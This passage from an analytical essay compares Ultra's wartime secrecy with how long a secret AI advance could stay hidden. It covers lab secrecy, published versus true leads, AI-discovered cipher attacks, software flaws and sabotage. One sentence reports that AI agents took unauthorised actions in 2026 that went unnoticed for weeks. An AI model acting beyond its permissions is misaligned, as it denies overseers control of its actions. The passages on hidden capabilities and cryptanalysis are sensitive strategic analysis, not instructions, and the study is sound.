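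A secret's survival is some evidence of good security, so "non sequitur" is slightly too strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ultra had a 90 per cent chance of staying secret through the war if its rules were sound and a 30 per cent chance if they were poor. Someone who first thought sound and poor rules equally likely should, on learning that the secret survived, put the chance that the rules were sound at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that they were poor. An agency that studies only its surviving secrets will also give credit to every precaution they had in common, including useless ones. It could learn more by comparing those secrets with ones it lost.

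According to Aldrich, the officials who had to hide Ultra in 1945 thought it almost impossible to keep the secret even for a few years. Anyone who compared German and British documents could see that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to be relying on agents. The officials were arguing for strict precautions, so they may have exaggerated the danger. But they made their forecast before they knew the outcome, so it was free of the hindsight that can affect later explanations. It suggests that people who knew a great deal about secrets did not expect one like this to last until 1974.

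### What a fair sample would contain

To find out how often codebreaking succeeds and how long it stays hidden, a researcher would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out. The researcher could take every cipher that a particular agency attacked between two dates, and record when the agency broke it, when it lost access and when the target found out. The sample would include failures and breaks that lasted only a week. If the target still did not know when the study ended, the researcher would record the secret as having lasted at least until then.

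The sample should also include false alarms, in which a government suspected a break that had not happened. If navies often have such suspicions and most are groundless, dismissing them might usually be right, even though the German navy looks foolish for dismissing its suspicions about Enigma in 1943. We can't tell from famous cases how common false alarms are, because few people write books about ciphers that somebody wrongly thought were broken.

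Parts of a fairer list exist for Enigma. *Enigma ciphers*, an online guide to the German navy's separate ciphers, includes failures as well as successes:

| British name | Used for | In use from | Broken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grampus | U-boats in the Black Sea | October 1943 | October 1943 |
| Bonito | Midget submarines and other small craft | March 1944 | May 1944; generally from July |
| Sunfish | U-boats and supply ships in the Far East | September 1941 | August 1943, intermittently |
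| Barracuda | Fleet operations | May 1941 | Never |

The Allies also never broke Thetis, which U-boats used for training in the Baltic. The guide's dates do not show why these ciphers went unbroken. A cipher could stay unread because its operators were careful, it carried too few messages, or nobody thought it worth the machine time.

Bletchley's internal histories sometimes discuss why a key went unbroken. *The History of Hut 6 Vol. 2* covers the section that attacked army and air force Enigma, and calls the German Security Police's key, TGD, one of Hut 6's "classic mysteries". The Poles had reportedly broken this key in 1937, but Hut 6 never broke it during the war. As far as its staff knew, the TGD operators never chose predictable message settings. The staff also never found a convincing case of the same message being sent in another key, which could have supplied a crib.

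The codebreakers attacked TGD with the same methods that worked on other Enigma keys and failed, but this time they didn't have the operators' careless habits and repeated messages that had helped them elsewhere. This failure is better evidence that carelessness made the difference than another success would be, though it isn't proof, since Hut 6 itself was puzzled by it.

Declassified records are most useful for showing how something happened, or that it can happen. Rejewski's equations show how a codebreaker could find the wiring of a machine he had never opened, and the German navy's report of October 1941 shows how its staff explained away the evidence. Missing cases don't make either record less reliable. One well-documented case is also enough to prove that a government can read a rival's messages for years while the rival investigates and finds nothing. We would need the missing cases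 to say how often this happens.

Even the agencies may not have full records of past cases. Ferris found that signals intelligence agencies had hidden their history from their own staff, who sometimes had to relearn how to solve problems their predecessors had handled well 20 years before.

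## Would a secret AI advance leave fewer traces than a broken cipher, or more?

A company could not easily hide that it was building powerful AI, because the data centres are enormous and their purpose is widely known, but it might hide for some months how good its newest system was. Similarly, a passer-by in wartime could see Bletchley's huts but could not tell which ciphers the staff had broken. But an AI secret can get out in more ways, because researchers can resign and join a competitor, and a thief who copies the right files gets a working system.

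### Who expects secrecy, and why

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will keep it secret for some months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. During those months, the company would use the system to automate its own research and build stronger ones. Its leaders would keep the secret because they feared a public backlash and did not want to spur on competitors, and perhaps also because they worried that the government would stop them. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

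Kokotajlo thinks an AI advance would be easier to keep secret than earlier projects in the industry, because AI would do much of the work. He mentions Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google planned for China, and Maven, a Pentagon project Google worked on. The press learned of both from Google employees in 2018. If AI systems wrote most of the code and ran the experiments, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would have to know what the newest system could do.

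A company could also control AI systems working on a secret project more tightly than Britain controlled Bletchley's codebreakers, who went home after their shifts. It can record every word a system produces, erase its memory of the project and give it no connection to the outside world.

Companies may also have a commercial motive to keep a model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which a company uses an AI system without making it available to anyone else. AI companies earn money by selling access to their models, but if a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner may gain more by keeping it, since competitors who bought access could speed up their own research. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that superintelligence will be its only product, so it would presumably keep every earlier system in-house.

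AI companies have already waited months or longer to release or announce some systems. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

So a company can have a leading model for half a year before the public can use it. That doesn't mean anyone was hiding an advantage, since companies need time to test a model, and Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for its caution over Voice Engine. All three examples are old, and companies publish little about what they use internally. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it.

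*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence, defined as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably not stay secret. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. China would then have good reason to attack an American project that was close to success. The United States could avoid that danger by concealing its progress, but Chinese intelligence could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and might steal the model itself.

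China could infer from most of these signs that a large project existed, but fewer of them would help it judge how close the project was to success, which the argument depends on China knowing. Electricity use, for example, would reveal little about this, because a data centre uses about as much just before a breakthrough as just after.

Spies could reveal what electricity use does not, and Kokotajlo agrees that China would probably find out. He expects the secret to be kept mainly from the public. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, but Stalin ended up better informed about it than American legislators. Similarly, Moscow learned of Venona years before the CIA was first officially briefed on it.

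This is partly why Kokotajlo opposes the secrecy he predicts. He used to think openness would make companies race harder, but he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. Secrecy would then mostly shut out the public and the outside scientists who could check whether the system was safe. He proposes that companies publish their internal models' test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to the models.

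### The rare comparison with codebreaking

Writers on AI more often compare it with the atomic bomb. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly do so when discussing superintelligence. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, part of a 2024 series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes how physicists argued in 1939 about publishing their work on nuclear fission. Edward Teller and others wanted to keep the results from the Nazis, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest the first years of the Cold War as the closest parallel.

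These comparisons suit questions about arms races and treaties. They are less helpful on concealment, because a nuclear test is hard to hide.

Few writers explicitly compare AI with wartime codebreaking, and neither of the two clearest examples claims that an AI advance would be invisible. Séb Krier, quoted by Stix and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that a few actors who used AI well could gain a head start comparable to "the decisive strategic edge gained by codebreakers during wartime". His point was that only a few people would understand the capability and know how to use it. *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* (Laird, 2026) stresses that AI developers, like the codebreakers, need secure buildings, reliable power, factories and trained staff.

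Laird also concludes that no side will keep an AI advantage for long. Bletchley is poor evidence for this, because Britain kept its advantage over Germany for about five years. His better argument is that companies and governments make money from AI by spreading it, which pushes them towards openness, whereas Britain had nothing to gain by selling decrypts.

### What an outsider could see

Owners of AI data centres don't need to disguise them, because they openly sell what the data centres produce. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million dedicated AI chips, and the largest sites are plainly visible in satellite photographs. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train the next product or run a secret project.

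An outsider could try to estimate how many chips a company has left for its own use. Suppose, with invented figures, that he estimates the company has 1,000,000 chips, give or take 200,000, and that its customers use 600,000, give or take 120,000. That leaves 400,000 for the company. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the remainder is √(200,000² + 120,000²), or about 233,000, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would be too small to detect this way. Even with exact figures, the outsider would not know what the company was doing with the 400,000.

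A government that started from nothing would find it harder to hide its work than a company that already owns data centres. It would have to buy chips in bulk, connect a new site to the electricity grid and recruit scientists whose colleagues would notice their absence. The signs that Katzke and Futerman list fit such a project better than they fit the company. Kokotajlo does allow for one case in which a company could not hide its work, where a system could become capable only by learning from millions of customers as they used it.

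The staff are a more serious risk to the secret than the buildings. Bletchley's codebreakers could not leave to work for the Germans, but AI researchers often move between competing companies and take what they know with them. Strict security would help, but Katzke and Futerman expect that close surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks could deter some of the best researchers.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, an invented figure far higher than the one Grimes took from PRISM. If 1,000 people know, the chance of a leak within nine months is 1 − exp(−1,000 × 0.01 × 0.75), or more than 99.9 per cent. If only 40 people know, it is 1 − exp(−40 × 0.01 × 0.75), or about 26 per cent. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI could therefore turn a near-certain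 leak into an unlikely one. Outsiders might notice the departures, but the company could plausibly attribute them to cost-cutting.

Someone also has to believe the leak. AI companies and their employees have made so many dramatic claims that people might dismiss a researcher who announced a breakthrough as another enthusiast. The German navy dismissed the Enigma warning of August 1943, which came without proof. A whistleblower at an AI company would need proof, such as test results or examples of the system's work. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early and ask for help with security, which would incline the White House to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

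Scientists can also give a secret away when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer printed work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Silence is a weaker clue in AI because companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep its competitive edge. If a laboratory already publishes little, outsiders cannot tell when it starts to hide something important.

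*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), warns the United States not to take comfort from other countries' silence, because those countries would try to hide any discovery that gave them a strategic advantage. The warning is sound, but silence isn't evidence of a breakthrough either, since a country that had discovered nothing would also be silent.

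Unlike Bletchley, AI companies have to please customers and investors, and anyone who pays to use their products can see what they are able to build. A company that released nothing while its competitors improved would soon lose business. It could avoid this by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for itself, and the sales would help pay for the secret work. If it needed more money, it might have to tell some investors the secret.

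Companies have also announced models that the public cannot use. Leicht's *Locked Down* observes that outsiders have already seen the beginnings of dangerous closed models at the leading developers. Announcing such a model reveals that it exists, whereas the British kept even the existence of Ultra secret.

Spies could take more from an AI company than they could from Bletchley. The decrypts that John Cairncross smuggled out did not let Moscow read the next day's Enigma messages. A trained AI model is stored in files as numbers called weights, and anyone who copied them and had enough chips to run the model could use it at once. In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued for much stricter security, complaining that the laboratories were handing the key secrets of AGI to China "on a silver platter". Kokotajlo expects the companies to improve their security.

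Successful espionage would not necessarily make the secret public, because a foreign agency that had stolen a model would want to protect its source. Katzke and Futerman add that a government can't simply hope for perfect security, because if the spies succeed, the rival keeps pace, and if they fail, the rival may attack out of fear of what it can't see.

### When AI makes the discovery

A company or government could also use AI to make a secret discovery in another field. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". Major research used to need many people, whom other states could watch. AI may reduce that need, but some discoveries will still require work outside the data centre. Someone who uses AI to design a better submarine detector still has to build it and test it at sea. A new attack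 on a cipher needs no such test, so it is the AI discovery least likely to leave a trace, and it closely resembles the wartime codebreaking discoveries.

Generous and colleagues use codebreaking to show how cheap this kind of search might become. They imagine six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, who might at best produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA. The team would cost $1.44 million a year. By their estimate, AI systems can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents. The AI search would then match the experts on value for money even if each attempt were 4.8 million times less likely to succeed than their one idea.

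This calculation overstates the machines' chances, because a thousand variations on one bad idea are not a thousand independent attempts. The method also works only when a solution is easy to check, as in factoring, where a computer just multiplies the proposed factors together. But a successful search would have needed almost no experts and too little computing for an outsider to notice.

It is less clear whether anyone could find a much better way of training AI so discreetly. On one view, this takes a lot of computing power, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one, so researchers have to test it at large scale. Pruet and colleagues observe that the developers who first reached important levels of capability had enormous computing resources. On the other view, better algorithms can reduce the need for computing power. Pruet and colleagues also note that algorithmic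 progress has been very fast, and a method that needed, say, a tenth of the usual computing power would let a developer train a leading model at a much less conspicuous site. If the first view is right, outsiders can at least guess which few companies to watch, though they still can't tell from the size of a data centre whether its owner has found such a method.

### How long would a lead last?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model with similar abilities, on 20 January 2025, so the public releases were just over four months apart. Later that year Generous and colleagues wrote that openly available models were not far behind the industry's own. Leicht also considers the leading developers' exclusive hold on the most dangerous models temporary.

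A published lag is the time between two releases, but a hidden lead is the time between two discoveries. If the leader had the capability for *a* months before releasing it, and the follower had it for *b* months before its own release, then:

true lead = published lag + *a* − *b*

Outsiders usually know only the published lag. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months shows how much the other two terms could matter:

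| Published lag | Leader's delay before release (*a*) | Follower's delay before release (*b*) | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 9 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 9 months | None | 13 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 9 months | −2 months: the "follower" was first |

So the same four-month lag could reflect a lead of more than a year or no lead at all. The calculation omits any model that its developer never releases.

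The gap between o1 and R1 may also understate how long a hidden lead would last. OpenAI kept the details to itself but had shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to aim for, as they did after Google announced its quantum attack. A company that said nothing would not give competitors that help, though it could still lose its lead to a departing employee, a spy or a competitor who had the same idea.

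Generous and colleagues think that even a lead of a few months, much shorter than the five years of Ultra, could bring a massive strategic advantage if AI progressed fast enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would require an extremely rapid jump, because if AI improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up.

We could learn little about such a jump from past lags. Suppose a company starts four months ahead of its competitor and then secretly uses AI to triple the speed of its research, while the competitor continues at the old pace (these figures are also invented). After six months, the company has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the competitor six, so the real gap has grown from four months to 16. If the company keeps releasing models that are only four months ahead, the published lag will not change.

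## Does it matter that codebreaking listens while AI systems can act?

The difference matters, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. Bletchley could read Enigma for years without changing anything in Germany. Most of the gains that people fear from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, new weapons and rapid economic growth, give no advantage until somebody uses them, and a rival can usually see the results. But AI can also help a state learn its rival's secrets without being noticed, and by December 2026 AI systems had found new attacks on ciphers.

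A passive advantage comes from learning something without touching the rival's systems, while using an active capability changes something the rival can observe. If nearly all of AI's gains were active, Ultra's long secrecy would be a poor guide to how long those gains could stay hidden.

### Which decisive advantages could work unseen?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways AI might give one state a decisive advantage over the others. It presents these as possibilities, not forecasts.

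| Claimed advantage | What its owner could hide | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Economic power from AI chips | Which AI systems drive the growth | Output, exports and prices |
| A cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure | The weapon, until its first use | Power cuts and failed networks |
| Devices that disable electronics with a pulse | The design | Tests and use |
| Advanced drones | The design and software | Factories, exercises and use |
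| A "transparent ocean" that exposes submarines | The analysis of sensor data | New sensors, if it needs any |
| Finding mobile nuclear launchers | Almost everything | Nothing before an attack |
| A "fog of war machine" that produces deceptions | That the signals are false | The signals themselves |
| Defence against ballistic missiles | The design and software | Interceptors and tests |
| Mass surveillance | The analysis of recordings | Cameras and arrests |

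The objection is strongest for economic growth, drones and missile defence, which all need factories or large numbers of machines. A state could perhaps hide the AI system that caused an economic boom, but its trading partners would notice the boom.

This argument is weaker for the cyberweapon. The victims would notice that their power stations had stopped, but by then the attack would already have succeeded. The British had to disguise each use of Ultra because they wanted to keep using it, whereas the owner of a weapon that wins in a single attack has to hide it only until that attack.

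Of the items on the list, finding submarines and mobile launchers is the closest to codebreaking. It is also among the most dangerous and the hardest to detect. Nuclear states rely on these weapons to survive a first strike and retaliate. If AI could find them in satellite pictures and recordings that a rival already collects, their crews would notice nothing. The rival would benefit even without attacking, because in a crisis it would know how much damage the other state could do in return.

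A state might also choose to reveal its advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first superintelligence to let its owner dominate everyone else. The owner could then stop other countries' AI programmes by force or by threat. A threat works only if the rival knows about the capability, whereas Britain would have lost Ultra by threatening Germany with it. Other experts in the same survey expect AI to automate much work without producing any weapon that lets one side prevail. If they are right, there will be no decisive advantage to hide, though smaller passive gains would remain.

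### Where AI only listens

David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI* that a good intelligence officer prefers to get secrets in ways the adversary doesn't know about. Programs can now check thousands of satellite images a minute for changes. The country being photographed cannot tell whether a person or a program is analyzing the images, or how much either can work out from them.

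*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) describes a similar change in street surveillance. A security service may already have far more camera footage than its staff could watch, nearly all of it innocent. AI can search this footage for the few movements that suggest a spy at work. Foreign spies can see the cameras but not the search. But people drop paper cups in the street every day, and occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a hidden memory card for an agent. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, doubts that any system could tell which one is the spy.

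Forecasting is passive too. A government that used AI to predict an opponent's next move from public information would not have to touch anything.

All these uses can become visible when somebody acts on them. If a security service arrests a spy, his agency will wonder what gave him away. If someone keeps anticipating an opponent's moves, the opponent may become as suspicious as Dönitz did. Codebreaking had the same problem. Comparing a decrypt with a cyberattack therefore means comparing learning with acting. It would be fairer to compare the decrypt with an AI system's reading of satellite pictures, and the cyberattack with the ambush of Admiral Yamamoto.

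AI agents took several unauthorised actions in 2026 that people later discovered, sometimes only after weeks or months, and nobody can count any that went unnoticed.

### AI's attacks on ciphers

AI systems have also begun to do cryptanalysis. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the AI company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview found mostly on its own.

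One attack was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview found a weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had thought that breaking the smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack reduced this to 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers had intended, and HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme.

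The second attack was against AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. It works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choice, which nobody could do.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer calls the AES result a small increment and takes the HAWK result much more seriously. The model found the HAWK attack by applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics. That suggests another developer with a similar model could have found it too, so a secret of this kind might not last long. The cryptographer also expects AI to make more progress against public-key ciphers than against ciphers like AES, because public-key ciphers depend on a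 few neatly structured mathematical problems that not many people have studied closely.

Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They could check the HAWK attack just by running it. The attacks that a spy would most want, those that recover real keys, are therefore easier to keep secret, because whoever finds one can test it without consulting anyone. A theoretical attack needs outside reviewers, who may tell others about it.

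Something like this happened in November 2026. Anthropic's models had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, the basis of new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The company shared drafts with independent cryptographers. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), other researchers learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month. Nearly two dozen cryptographers then formed a review group whose purpose was at first unclear. Rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking, and Elon Musk repeated them (Metz, *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*).

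The real result, published on 30 November, was much less alarming. The attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits (about 10³⁰¹), which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Word of a discovery had got out within about two weeks, but the rumour named the wrong cipher, so a foreign intelligence service that believed it would have prepared for the wrong emergency.

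Two days later American agencies announced discoveries that may have been more serious. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies had privately told the government about these discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies named neither the companies nor the systems, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. An American official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

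This is the closest modern parallel to a secret break, although outsiders cannot tell how serious it is. They know about it only because the companies told the government and the government told everyone else. If one of the companies had kept its discovery to itself, or a spy agency had made it first, users of the affected systems would have seen no sign of it.

Researchers can measure how good the available models are at codebreaking. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests models on 191 codebreaking tasks. In these tests, models found a previously unknown attack on a cipher called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. But outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that its owner does not share.

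### Software flaws before and after repair

A flaw in a program can let an attacker break into the computers that run it. Anyone can look for flaws in their own copy of the program, so finding one and keeping it secret is as passive as reading a decrypted message. Using the flaw is active, because the attacker has to send something to a rival's computer, and that may leave evidence, as the forged signature in the Flame malware did.

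AI has made such flaws much easier to find. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to secure important software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details.

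Anthropic says that the model lists possible flaws and that people check them before reporting the real ones to the software's maintainers. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a repair becomes available, whichever comes first. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* notes that the published flaws therefore lag behind what the models can do. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* reports that the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software to maintainers, and that one version of the Firefox browser contained repairs for 271.

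A repair removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, no matter who else knew about the flaw. The Germans had to suspect that someone was reading Enigma before they would pay to replace it, but Firefox's makers could shut out a foreign agency that was using the flaw without suspecting it was there. Publication alone is less reliable because it also informs attackers. Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into an attack that works on any computer without the repair. The 45 days give people time to install it.

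An agency that knows many secret flaws would be harder to shut out than one that knows only one. Suppose, for illustration, that it knows 20 and that each has a 50 per cent chance of being repaired in any year. After three years, each flaw has a 1 in 8 chance of still working, so there is a 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93 per cent, chance that at least one still works. After five years, that chance is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47 per cent.

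This assumes that the repairs are independent. If defenders use AI to search a whole browser and repair hundreds of flaws at once, the agency could lose most of the flaws it had collected for that browser in a day. But it would still have the model that found them. If that model was better than the defenders', the agency could use it to look for new flaws, as codebreakers used the bombes to search for the next Enigma key when the old one expired.

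### What could a rival change?

A government that suspects its cipher has been broken can replace it, but not quickly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move to ciphers that resist quantum computers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum to the agencies, gives instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, depending on what the cipher is for, and until 2035 to move the rest.

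After the companies' disclosures in December, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to upgrade their encryption faster. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the agency also wants "cryptographic agility", which means building systems whose owners can quickly swap one cipher for another. Some equipment has its cipher built in for life and would have to be replaced. The NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had broken them, so a rival cannot learn from the guidance which discovery prompted the warning.

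A new cipher does not protect old messages either. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they hope to read later, as the Americans did with the Venona messages.

The cryptographers' review group recommends combining ciphers based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose each of two ciphers has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly broken (an invented figure). If the breaks are independent, the chance that both are broken is only 1 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's AI can break almost any cipher, the chance of losing both is at least 5 per cent, however different their mathematics. A second cipher therefore protects much better against a single mathematical discovery than against a rival who has become better at making such discoveries.

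The same is true outside cryptography. A state that feared a rival's general lead in AI could replace its ciphers and repair its software, but the rival's AI might still find its submarines, design better drones and discover flaws in the new software. The state would have to narrow the lead itself, for example by speeding up its own AI programme or stealing the rival's models. Hendrycks and colleagues add sabotage as an option, from secretly spoiling a training run to attacking data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from a bid for dominance.

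These responses cost more than a new cipher and may prevent less. If p is the probability that the rival has the advantage, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss a response would prevent and C is the cost of responding, then the response is worthwhile when p is greater than C / (e × L). With invented figures:

| Response | Cost C | Share prevented e | Worthwhile above this probability if L is 100 | If L is 1,000 |
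|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a cipher | 5 | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Speed up one's own AI programme | 20 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Sabotage the rival's data centres | 60 | 80% | 75% | 7.5% |

If the expected loss is moderate, a government needs strong evidence before it resorts to sabotage. If it believes the rival's lead would be decisive, the loss is ten times larger in this example, and a suspicion just strong enough to justify a new cipher could almost justify an attack. If the government is wrong and attacks a harmless data centre, it may start a war, whereas a navy that replaces a sound cipher only wastes some money.

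Sabotage would also come too late to prevent some passive gains. If a data centre's owner has already written down and copied an attack on a cipher, destroying the data centre does not destroy the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan works best against a project that still needs months of computing, but the HAWK attack took 60 hours.

The owner's reasons for secrecy also change. Britain hid Ultra mainly because Germany could have ended it by changing its machines, which would have been a surer remedy than bombing Bletchley. An AI model keeps working after a rival finds out about it, so its owner has less to lose from discovery in that respect and may want to show the model off to customers or enemies. But if the rival's best remedy is to attack the project, the owner has a strong reason to hide it until it is too late to stop.

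Such leads may also be short, which is a reason to use them early. American agencies expect criminals and hostile states to acquire the new AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their data centres more transparent, so that no state attacks out of fear. This transparency could reveal a large training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal what the finished model had discovered. A government could announce a model as openly as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and still keep the software flaws the model found secret for its own use.
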